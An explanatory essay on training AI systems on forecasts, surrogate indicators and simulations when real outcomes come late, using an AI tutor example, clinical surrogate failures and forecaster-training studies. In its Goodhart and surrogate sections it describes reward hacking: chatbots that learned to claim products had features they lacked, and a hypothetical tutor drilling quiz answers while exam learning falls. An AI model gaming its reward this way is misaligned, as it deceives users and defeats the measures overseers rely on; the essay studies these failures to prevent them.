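# Using forecasts, simulations and early indicators to reward AI when real outcomes come too late

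## Why outcomes arrive too late and what can stand in for them

Many effects of an AI system appear long after it acts. A medical assistant's advice can affect a patient's health years later, and a tutor's explanations can affect what a student remembers the following spring. Training needs a score much sooner. One option is to reward the system now based on a predicted outcome, then check the prediction once the real outcome is known. The prediction can come from an early measurement, a forecast, a simulation or the prices in a betting market.

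In machine learning, the AI system in training is called the policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. The predictor is whatever supplies the predicted outcome. The realized outcome is what actually happened, once anyone can observe it.

### How a reward trains a policy

Suppose the policy is a language model that tutors mathematics. A student sends a wrong answer, and the policy writes several candidate replies. Each reply receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies slightly more likely in similar situations. Over many thousands of rounds, the policy shifts towards the kinds of reply that score highly. The algorithm works the same way whether the reward tracks learning or flattery, and it can't update the model until the reward is available.

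If outcome data arrive quickly, developers can tolerate a flawed policy for a while because they can correct it during use. *Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) makes this condition precise. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour counts, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, and let k be the latency, the number of decisions made before the system has trained on the results of an earlier one. Over T decisions, the goal is to fall short of an aligned system by at most a constant times ρk√T, so that the average shortfall per decision shrinks as T grows. But this bound is useful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

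A late outcome increases k. Christiano acknowledges in passing that the best decision may depend on facts that give no feedback until years later, so nobody can compute the true value of each decision at the time. He settles for the weaker goal of doing as well as an aligned system in expectation. This replaces the actual result with an expected one, so the evaluation depends on where the expectation comes from.

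### A tutor and a test one year later

For example, a university might offer its students an AI tutor to increase what they know a year later. The policy maps the conversation so far to the tutor's next reply. The realized outcome is the student's score on a test taken twelve months later without AI help.

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the University of Maryland was considering an AI assistant for all 40,000 of its students. If each student had two sessions a week for thirty teaching weeks, with ten replies a session, they would each receive 600 replies a year. Counting each reply as a decision, the assistant would make 24 million decisions before anyone knew the one-year outcome of the first. If only 15% of students used it, the total would still be 3.6 million. If all students used it and a trustworthy score were available every week, the assistant would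 make 800,000 decisions before each score, one-thirtieth of the yearly total.

No single reply matters much, so ρ is tiny, but small effects add up across replies and students. Giving the answer away too early does a student almost no harm once, but if it were a habit, a whole cohort would be exposed to it for a year, and testing a corrected version would take another year. The late scores also provide little training signal, because each student has only one test result for 600 replies.

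Maryland's provost asked for a trial before the rollout, and the result was discouraging. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) randomized access to the assistant among 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 undergraduates. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and answered from materials the instructors had chosen. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations (SD) and recorded participation on the course website by 0.90 SD. Across all courses, it lowered grades by 0.29 SD, with weaker statistical support. Effects on homework scores were null or negative.

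This is doubtful evidence against tutoring itself. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and that only two instructors ended the term with its tutoring mode switched on. If the whole effect came from the students who used it, and uptake in the matched sections was similar, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD, which is hard to believe. The trial supports the more modest conclusion that a university can add a plausible tool, with good intentions and a capable model, and see no gain at the end of term.

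*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) also reports the opposite result. Instructors designed their own AI tools, and the trial measured learning mostly by supervised exams on paper. Scores rose by 0.26 SD when the analysis compared classes and 0.32 SD when it compared students, but engagement and satisfaction did not detectably change. Anyone relying on course evaluations and activity logs would have concluded that the tools did nothing, though the engagement measures differed from class to class and may have been too crude to detect a change.

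Neither trial waited a year, and few studies do. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutors built on large language models. Ten measured learning in human students, and one measured transfer to new material or delayed retention. Waiting matters because early success may not last. In a mathematics experiment, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found that a mastery rule got more students to three correct answers in a row but did not by itself improve delayed learning.

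### Five substitutes for the late outcome

Five kinds of predictor can supply a number while the tutor is still in training.

| Substitute | What it is | What it would predict for the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Leading indicator | An early measurement, with a formula that ties it to the later outcome | Next year's test score, from a quiz one week after the lesson |
| Forecaster | A person or model that gives probabilities for future events | The probability that this student passes next year's test, given the conversation |
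| World model | A learned model of what follows from an action | The student's year after a given reply: practice, forgetting, later courses, final score |
| Simulated user | A model that plays the part of a person who interacts with the system | What the student writes back, and whether they solve the next problem |
| Prediction market | Traders who buy and sell contracts that pay out according to the outcome | The average score next year if the university adopts one version of the tutor, and if it adopts another |

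The five stand-ins overlap. A forecaster may use a leading indicator, and a simulated student is a world model of one person. They differ more in how far ahead they reach. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built simulated students because feedback from real ones is slow and costly to collect, and used one of them as the reward for training a chess tutor. Expert players rated that tutor above a version without the extra training, but they judged the quality of the tutoring, not what any pupil retained. The simulation predicts how a player responds to guidance on a given position, and a further prediction is needed to estimate what the player will know next year.

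People used stand-ins for late outcomes before language models existed. In medicine, these are called surrogate endpoints. A trial of a heart drug may track blood pressure for some months when the real question is how many patients will have strokes over the next decade. Reinforcement learning uses a value estimate, which is a learned prediction of all the reward still to come from a given situation. Methods such as temporal-difference learning use this estimate before that reward appears.

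The market version comes largely from the economist Robin Hanson, who proposed in the 1990s that patrons of science fund betting markets. In Hanson's example, traders bet on a country's future productivity, conditional on what it spends on sports and on science, and the prices give a consensus estimate of how productivity depends on that spending. Critics objected that traders would wait too long for their money. Hanson answered that long and uncertain waits are part of research under any funding scheme, and that patrons could pay on more frequent but less fundamental milestones, which would serve as leading indicators.

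### Rewarding accuracy and rewarding a good forecast

Any such scheme involves two different rewards, and mixing them up causes much confusion. Write p for the forecaster's predicted probability that the student succeeds and y for the result, 1 or 0. The scheme rewards the forecaster for accuracy, measured by how closely p matches y once the result is known. It rewards the policy for actions that lead to a high p, without using y.

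Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, kept the two apart in a way that is easy to follow. They started with a model already trained to predict whether a student will answer correctly in the next turn. Given one dialogue turn with a correct answer and one without, it would rank them in the right order about 76% of the time. They then collected candidate tutor replies from human tutors and several language models, and gave each reply the score

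s = λy + (1 − λ)r,

where y is here the predicted probability of a correct answer, r is a rating of teaching quality from GPT-4o, and λ was 0.5. Whenever two replies to the same student differed by more than 0.1, the pair became a training example, and the tutor learned to make the better-scoring reply more probable than the other.

Training raised the predicted chance of a correct answer to 0.65, compared with 0.45 for the human tutors' replies. But the 0.65 came from the same model whose predictions the policy was trained to raise, and no real students took part, as Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge. Even in the dialogue data, GPT-3.5 played the students. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to raise a forecast one turn ahead, but it did not test whether students would learn more.

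Swapping the two rewards would give both the forecaster and the policy bad incentives. A forecaster rewarded for higher forecasts would predict certain success for everyone. A policy rewarded for forecast accuracy could do very well by making students fail reliably, since certain failure is as easy to predict as certain success.

### Scoring rules that make honesty pay

Some formulas for rewarding accurate forecasts encourage exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that a student has a 70% chance of passing, and the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An honest report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A report of 1 has an expected penalty of only 0.3, so the forecaster does better by claiming to be certain.

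Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up this kind of problem for weather forecasts, and the remedy is to square the distance. The Brier score is (p − y)², and lower is better. With the same 70% belief:

- reporting 0.7 costs 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average;
- reporting 0.9 costs 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25;
- reporting 0.5 costs 0.25 whatever happens.

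Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest at p = q. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, shows in its proof that no forecaster can remove the q(1 − q) term. That term is zero when q is 0 or 1, so a policy with the wrong reward could improve its score by failing reliably.

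*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines S(P, Q) as the average penalty for a forecaster who reports the distribution P when the outcome follows Q. The scoring rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. If the score is a reward rather than a penalty, the inequality reverses.

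A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to report what it believes, but it doesn't make the belief true, and it assumes that the report doesn't affect the event. It also can't score a forecast until the answer is known. For a one-year outcome, the delay therefore moves from training the policy to training the forecaster, which has to learn from older or faster-resolving questions and apply that skill to the new one. Relying on incentives for very long-term predictions assumes that a model is "trying" to lower its training loss, and Christiano called that approach "basically a dead end" in his 2021 post. He gave little argument for this judgement, but anyone who trains a policy on distant forecasts needs an answer to it.

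### Goodhart's law

Even an honest and fairly accurate predictor can fail once a policy trains against it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a pattern found in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In training, the pressure is optimization pressure: how hard the process pushes for a higher predicted outcome. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which the collapse happens, and the tutor can suffer from each:

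- Regressional: choosing the replies with the highest predictions also selects for predictions that happened to err upwards, so the realized outcomes come in lower than predicted.
- Extremal: hard optimization leads to replies unlike any in the predictor's data, where the old link between prediction and learning may no longer hold.
- Causal: the tutor acts on the measurement and not on what it measures, for instance by drilling next week's quiz questions.
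- Adversarial: an agent with aims of its own exploits the measure, as when students who want the credit feed the quiz to another chatbot.

The regressional form is unavoidable with any imperfect measure, though a good predictor keeps it small. The causal form can turn a gain into a loss, and ordinary user ratings are vulnerable to it. A rating at the end of a conversation is largely the user's forecast of how the advice will turn out, and the user bases that forecast on text the AI system wrote. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping chatbots on such ratings. Satisfaction climbed throughout training while the customers' true utility fell below zero, because the chatbots learned to claim features that the products lacked. Ratings also rose while true utility dropped in restaurant recommendation and course advising. When the evaluators saw a simulated outcome of the purchase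 before rating the conversation, utility and satisfaction rose together.

A language model played the customers in the training runs, so the size of the effect among real shoppers is uncertain. In a separate study, human participants were also more satisfied with the chatbots trained on simulated outcomes and got better results from them.

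## Choosing an early indicator and checking that it tracks the outcome

A leading indicator is often the cheapest substitute for a late outcome, because the developer needs only old records and a formula. For the university tutor, the records would cover students from earlier years, with the quiz each student took a week after a lesson and the exam each took a year later. The developer then works in three steps:

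1. List early measurements that might reflect the tutor's effect on the exam, such as the quiz, homework done without help and attendance.
2. Fit the exam score on those measurements in the old records. Linear regression will do, though other prediction methods also work.
3. Take the same measurements from students who use the new tutor, and put them into the fitted formula to get a predicted exam score.

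The developer estimates the new tutor's effect on exam scores by subtracting the average prediction under the old tutor from the average under the new one. To train the tutor, the developer rewards it with the predicted score, which is available after a week instead of a year.

### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out the conditions under which this procedure gives the right answer. They combine two datasets. In the experimental sample, E, researchers know who received the treatment W and how the early indicators S turned out, but they don't yet have the late outcome Y. In the observational sample, O, they have S and Y but don't know who received the treatment. Both samples include background characteristics X, such as earlier grades. The surrogate index is the average late outcome, in the old data, of people with given indicators and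 background:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, sample O].

In a randomized experiment, the estimated long-term effect is the average of μ(S, X) among treated people minus its average among untreated people. If the formula is linear, this reduces to

effect on Y = γ₁ × (effect on S₁) + γ₂ × (effect on S₂) + …,

where each γ is an indicator's regression coefficient in the old data.

The method needs the treatment in the experiment to be as good as random given X, which randomization ensures. It also needs two stronger assumptions, in which ⊥ means "is independent of".

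**Surrogacy** means that W ⊥ Y | S, X in sample E. Among students with the same indicators and background, knowing which tutor they had doesn't help predict their exam scores. This fails if the tutor affects exam scores in a way the indicators miss, for example by making students less willing to work alone. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes such effects as common in practice. Surrogacy also fails if something unrecorded, such as motivation, raises both quiz and exam scores.

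**Comparability** (sample ⊥ Y | S, X) means that people with the same indicators (S) and background (X) have the same distribution of late outcomes (Y) in both datasets. For example, students who score 80 on a quiz this year must have the same exam prospects as similar students who scored 80 in the old records. They won't if the quiz has become easier.

Nobody can check these assumptions with the two samples alone, because no person in them has both W and Y on record.

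The surrogacy condition comes from medical statistics. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Prentice (1989) wanted to reserve the word "surrogate" for a measurement that gives a valid test of whether a treatment affects the true endpoint at all. This requires that, given the surrogate's history up to any time, the rate of the true endpoint at that time does not depend on the treatment. Researchers can test this condition in a trial that records treatment, surrogate and endpoint for the same patients. Athey and colleagues instead want to estimate the size of the effect before the endpoint arrives, using a link between surrogate and endpoint learned from other people. They therefore also need comparability, an assumption that earlier work had left implicit.

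### Six quarters of data for a nine-year outcome

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues for Independence, a 1980s Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, a randomized trial had assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers had tracked their employment for nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside the late results from Riverside and fitted the index on 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. They checked how many quarters of early employment, earnings and welfare records they needed to recover the programme's effect on the nine-year average employment rate.

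| Estimate | Effect on employment rate (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes over nine years | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Surrogate index from one quarter | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Surrogate index from two quarters | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Surrogate index from six quarters | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| Average effect in the first six quarters, without the index | 11.7 | 1.0 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the real effect, seven and a half years early. Assuming that the early effect would last would have given an estimate almost double the real effect. The paper's abstract reports a 35% reduction in standard errors, although the figures above imply a reduction of about half. The index is more precise because it leaves out variation in the outcome that the indicators don't predict. But the standard error can be small even when an assumption behind the index fails. With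 one quarter of data, the index was more than five points off, with a standard error of 0.3.

The test was somewhat easier than it looks because the outcome was an average over all 36 quarters, including the first six, which contained about 30% of the total effect. Without the nine-year results, nobody could have been sure that six quarters were enough and two weren't.

Athey and colleagues had the real outcomes for Riverside, so they could also run a direct-effect test. They regressed the late outcome on the indicators, the background characteristics and the treatment. Under surrogacy, the coefficient on the treatment should be zero. With one quarter of indicators it was 5.2 points, almost exactly the amount the one-quarter index had missed. With six quarters it was 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.8, which passes the test. But a direct effect of up to about 2 points, nearly a third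 of the total, is still consistent with the data.

Comparability failed a similar test. Among people with the same six quarters of indicators, those in Riverside had an employment rate 1.1 percentage points lower than those elsewhere, a statistically significant difference. A constant gap like this cancels out when researchers subtract the untreated average from the treated one, which may be why the estimate was still close.

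### Nine trials in development economics

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) had less success in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*. They used nine randomized trials of programmes such as cash transfers, deworming and psychotherapy, with outcomes measured 5 to 20 years after treatment. In their main analysis, they fitted the index on each trial's own control group, which should make comparability much easier to satisfy. They then compared the index's estimates with the long-term effects measured in the trials.

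Bernard and colleagues tried ten versions of the method, and all of them underestimated the effects, by 0.05 to 0.07 SD on average. The average true effect was 0.105 SD, so the index recovered roughly a third to a half of it. In a typical trial, a true effect of 0.3 SD would have come out at about 0.09 SD. Standard errors were about half those from the real outcomes, as in the job-training test. They suspect that the surveys missed some of the ways the programmes worked.

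Bernard and colleagues suggest reading the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. This makes sense for a programme that helps people, but an index that shrinks effects towards zero would also understate harm. Shrinkage alone would matter little for training, because multiplying every reward by 0.3 leaves the ranking of tutors unchanged. It is a bigger problem that the errors varied from case to case. Even in the version designed for this purpose, their standard deviation was about 0.09, nearly as large as the average effect, so the index could easily rank two programmes in the wrong order.

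### How far surrogacy can fail

Researchers can calculate how large a violation of surrogacy would have to be to change their conclusion. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) allows the treatment and the late outcome to remain related among people with the same indicators and background. It measures this remaining relation with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and equals 0 if surrogacy holds.

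They applied the method to a programme in Pakistan that gave productive assets to randomly selected poor households. They used five welfare measures taken after two years to predict the value of a household's assets after three. With tau at zero, the estimated effect was not significantly different from zero. Once tau passed about 0.032, which is a very weak relation, it was significantly positive. If tau could take any value, the effect could be anything from a loss of $132 to a gain of $149.

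That full range is too pessimistic for most purposes, since its ends are calculated by assuming that the indicators carry none of the treatment's effect. Researchers can narrow it if they know whether the part of the effect that the indicators miss is positive or negative. For example, smaller school classes probably do some good that test scores don't capture, so an index of test scores would give a lower bound on their benefit. A developer who trains a tutor on quiz scores can't make this argument. Training favours anything that raises quiz scores, including habits that lower exam scores, so the effect that the quiz misses may well be negative.

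### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Medicine has a well-known case of a large negative leftover effect. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are at higher risk of sudden death, and some drugs suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) noted that nobody knew whether the drugs also reduced the risk of death. The trial randomized only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the drugs were sure to do well on this indicator.

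The investigators stopped the use of two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to the final results in NEJM Journal Watch. A second trial, of another drug, also ended early because of excess deaths, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

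Extra beats did predict death among heart attack survivors in general, so an index fitted on old patient records would have favoured the drugs. But the drugs also affected survival in some other way, and the final analysis could not explain how. The result applies to a narrow group, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for extending it to patients with other heart conditions. Fan and colleagues mention a similar case, in which hormone replacement therapies lowered LDL cholesterol, a standard indicator of heart risk, but increased cardiovascular disease.

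### When the indicator becomes the reward

In the job-training and heart trials, people first chose a treatment and then used an early indicator to judge it. AI training instead uses the indicator to choose the treatment, which makes surrogacy much harder to defend.

Suppose that among students who used the old tutor, those who scored ten points higher on the one-week quiz tended to score five points higher on the exam. The fitted formula therefore adds half an exam point for every quiz point. The developer trains a new tutor using this formula as the reward, and it learns to give hints that closely match the quiz questions. Quiz scores rise by ten points, so the formula predicts a gain of five points on the exam. But the students have practised less on their own, and their exam scores fall by two points, which is seven points below the prediction.

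Even if the formula had predicted every earlier student's exam score perfectly, it would have made the same mistake, because those students mostly raised their quiz scores by understanding the material, and none did so through hints. This is consistent with the evidence from the nine trials, where Bernard and colleagues found no sign that the index was less biased when the formula predicted better in the old data.

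Training also makes the mistake more likely over time. If hints raise quiz scores more easily than good explanations do, the tutor will learn to give more hints, as Goodhart's law suggests.

Experience from online platforms suggests that early results can be a good guide to later ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, all with long experience of using short experiments to make decisions about long-term results. Most thought effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. In an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months in 95% of cases.

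The exceptions are closer to the tutor's situation. The experts singled out changes to content quality as one type. Facebook removed some quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. One expert also described how a team can break a reliable indicator by targeting it. Engagement after 7 days might predict engagement after 60 days in past experiments, but a team could raise the 7-day figure by notifying every user on the seventh day, and there would be no reason to expect the effect to last.

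The job-training result is a partial counterexample. Riverside's programme urged people to take any job they could find, which could have raised early employment without doing much for employment later. The index's prediction still came close, although the other three sites put more emphasis on training. So an indicator can stay accurate under some direct pressure. But Riverside's staff followed a single strategy rather than searching thousands of alternatives for the one with the highest predicted employment.

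### Checks that remain

One check is to use several indicators that are hard to inflate together. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who wants to predict purchases. Clickbait inflates clicks, so a formula that also includes time spent on the seller's website will probably be less biased.

For the tutor, the university could add a short closed-book test with new problems. Suppose that in the old records the exam score rises by 0.2 points for each quiz point and by 0.5 points for each point on the closed-book test. If the tutor's hints raise the quiz score by ten points and lower the closed-book score by eight, the formula predicts an exam score change of 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = −2 points, which is correct. However, because the formula still gives the quiz some weight, hints that raised the quiz score by ten points and left the closed-book score unchanged would raise the predicted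 exam score by two points, and further training would push the tutor towards such hints.

Developers can also fit the formula on trials of many different tutors. Each trial provides one data point, made up of the tutor's average effects on the quiz and the exam. If some tutors rely on hints and others on explanation or practice, the fit will show how far quiz gains from different sources carry over to the exam. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) shows that using these averages relaxes both the surrogacy and comparability assumptions. But this method needs at least as many trials as indicators, and usually far more.

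Chance differences between groups can distort this fit. If the group with the new tutor happens to include more able students, its quiz and exam scores will both be higher, even if the tutor has no effect. Over many small trials, this creates a link between quiz effects and exam effects that reflects only differences between students. One remedy Sigerson and colleagues describe is to split each trial at random into two halves, then take the quiz effect from one half and the exam effect from the other.

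The experts in Sigerson's workshop generally agreed that an index works well only for the class of experiments it came from. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) adds that one accurate prediction doesn't imply that the index will be accurate in other studies. A good record across trials with hand-designed tutors may therefore be little evidence that the index will be accurate for a tutor that has trained on it for weeks.

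The most informative check is a direct-effect test on the trained tutor. The university randomly assigns students to the old or the new tutor, waits for the exam, and regresses exam scores on quiz scores and on which tutor each student had. In the example with hints, the coefficient on the new tutor would be −7, meaning that among students with equal quiz scores, those with the new tutor would score seven points lower on the exam. If exam scores have an SD of 15 points, roughly 75 students per tutor would usually be enough to detect this. Detecting a one-point effect would take about 3,500 students per tutor, so a small trial could easily miss a modest harm.

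This test depends on the late outcome, so its result comes a year after the tutor has taught the students. The developer can then use the result to correct the formula, but until then has to rely on tests of earlier versions of the tutor. If an earlier version passes, that is weak evidence that a later one would, because the tutor may not have learned to give the hints until the additional training.

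## Training a forecaster on questions whose answers are known

A surrogate index uses only the few measurements in its formula. A forecaster based on a language model can read a whole tutoring conversation, or a month of news, and estimate a probability from it. But training it requires questions with known answers, and waiting for new questions to resolve would bring back the delay.

Researchers can avoid waiting for outcomes by asking a forecaster about events that have already happened. A language model is trained on text collected before a cutoff date, so that text doesn't reveal how later events turned out. Researchers can pose a question about one of these events, hide everything published after the question's date, and score the forecast immediately. The university could do this with former students by giving the forecaster a conversation from two years ago and asking whether the student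 passed the exam a year later.

This approach goes back at least to the benchmarks ForecastQA (2021) and Autocast (2022), which tested how well models could predict events from news published before a set date. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues sampled several chains of reasoning for each question and fine-tuned a model on the ones whose forecasts scored best. Later projects use reinforcement learning, so the model also learns from its bad forecasts.

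### The training pipeline

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used a fairly simple version of the procedure:

1. Write the questions. A language model reads news published up to a certain date and writes yes-or-no questions about events that should resolve later.
2. Freeze the information. The forecaster receives only articles published by that date.
3. Sample several forecasts. The forecaster reasons about each question four times, and each attempt ends in a probability.
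4. Score the forecasts. A second model reads later news and decides whether the event happened. A proper scoring rule then gives each forecast a reward.
5. Update the forecaster. The algorithm makes the reasoning behind the better forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind the worse ones less likely.

The second model never reads the forecasts, so the forecaster can't win a better score by being persuasive.

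The last step usually relies on group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening and the four forecasts are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Each forecast's advantage is the group's average Brier score minus its own, so a positive number means that it did better than average. (Turtel and colleagues used a logarithmic score, but the steps are the same.)

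| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Advantage | Brier score if it doesn't | Advantage | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | −0.375 | 0.04 | +0.325 | −0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.015 | 0.25 | +0.115 | +0.055 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | +0.105 | 0.36 | +0.005 | +0.065 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | +0.255 | 0.81 | −0.445 | −0.025 |

If the event happens, the algorithm reinforces the overconfident forecast of 0.9 most strongly, and if it doesn't, the forecast of 0.2. Any single question can therefore reinforce a wrong forecast, but over many similar questions the algorithm reinforces the correct forecast of 0.6 the most.

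The standard form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and this result no longer holds. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.23 if the event happens and 0.28 if it doesn't, so the division gives more weight to the cases where it happens. Training then pushes the model towards a forecast of about 0.64, and the expected advantage of the 0.9 forecast changes from negative to positive.

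Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *ALPHABET* that, in general, if outcome k has probability q(k) and the forecasts' scores have standard deviation σ(k) when k occurs, training with large groups pushes forecasts towards probabilities proportional to q(k)/σ(k). In their experiments, dividing by the standard deviation made forecasts too extreme and worsened their Brier scores, although the answer they rated most likely was right about as often as before. The remedy is to subtract the average score without dividing, as Turtel and colleagues also did.

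### Results from four projects

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model called OpenForecaster on questions with no fixed list of answers, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the forecaster search for its own evidence during training, as Ye and colleagues did. Many of the questions come from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and Polymarket, a prediction market.

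| Project | Model trained | Training questions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | About 54,000 | Better Brier-type score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 open-ended questions |
| Turtel and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 Metaculus questions |
| Afifi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,113 | Brier score of 0.254 on 265 Polymarket questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 |
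| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028, most of them asked on several dates | Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 events, many with more than two options |

Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the model in *Future-as-Label* was almost useless as a forecaster before training. Afterwards it beat a model seven times its size, which scored 0.211. The gain is probably much too large to be due to chance. Even if training typically moved the score on a single question by 0.3 in either direction, the standard error of the average change would be about 0.018, roughly a quarter of the gain. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies also fell from 0.22 to 0.10, which suggests that much of the improvement came from assigning better probabilities to what the model could already work out. Turtel and colleagues have a commercial interest in this result, since their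 company sells the tool that generated the questions.

OpenForecaster's results are harder to judge because, with 302 test questions, an accuracy figure has a standard error of up to 2.9 percentage points. The same training raised the accuracy of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by 25 points, which is far too much to be luck, but narrow leads over larger models could be luck. Ye and colleagues also tried the OpenForecaster method on GLM-4.5-Air, in a setting where the model searches for its own evidence. The Brier score got slightly worse on one benchmark and slightly better on another, both within the margin of error. After training, the model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4. Ye and colleagues think this is because it had learned from articles chosen in advance and never practised looking for them.

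Afifi and colleagues' model was not measurably better than Claude Opus 4.5, although they describe it as ahead of every frontier model they tested. Even if the two models' scores differed by only 0.1 on a typical question, the standard error would be 0.006, three times the lead. Both models also did slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The questions were hard, because the researchers kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%, but the market price did better, scoring 0.189. Training more clearly improved the model's calibration, reducing the error from 0.185 to 0.128, and increased the share of questions on which it submitted a forecast from 79% to nearly all.

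The AlphaBet result is the best supported. Its Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the options, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Giving every option the same probability scores 0.771. The 95% interval was 0.685 to 0.777 before training and 0.574 to 0.677 after, with no overlap. Ye and colleagues then tested where the gain came from by giving different models the same sets of articles. Scores improved by 0.011 to 0.016 when models used the articles that the trained model had found. With identical articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, so most of the gain came from better judgement of the evidence.

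Ye and colleagues also found that they could easily get more out of each resolved question by asking it on several dates before the event. This lowered the Brier score from 0.668, with one date per event, to 0.626. The improvement was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, but only 0.017 in the last three days. The forecaster still did considerably worse than market prices.

### Comparison with experts and markets

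The most reliable comparisons use questions that nobody can answer yet. Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions, and it hides the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 season. The difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

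This does not prove that AI systems and professionals forecast equally well. In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus measured a 1.25-point lead for the professionals over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from a professional lead of 4.87 points to an AI lead of 2.37. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest. de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that an AI system ranked first on 20 August and that AI held five of the top ten places.

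Results from ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new questions, support the same conclusion. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the human forecasts date from 2024 and the AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

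Market prices are harder to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 423,396 resolved forecasts on ForecastBench questions that came from markets and forecasting sites. The benchmark shows participants a recent market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of entries. The two that came closest were an AI system from the company Cassi and the median superforecaster.

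Simple systems do much worse without a market price. ForecastBench runs baseline models that don't search the news, and scores them on an index where always answering 50% earns 50 points. These models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by copying the price. The tutor's forecaster would have no price to use, because nobody trades on whether a particular student will pass an exam.

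The tutor's forecaster would also face a different kind of question, because the reward for a reply depends on what will happen if the tutor gives that reply, while tournament questions are mostly about what will happen. Alexander (2026) judges in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts like these among the remaining challenges.

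### How results get inflated

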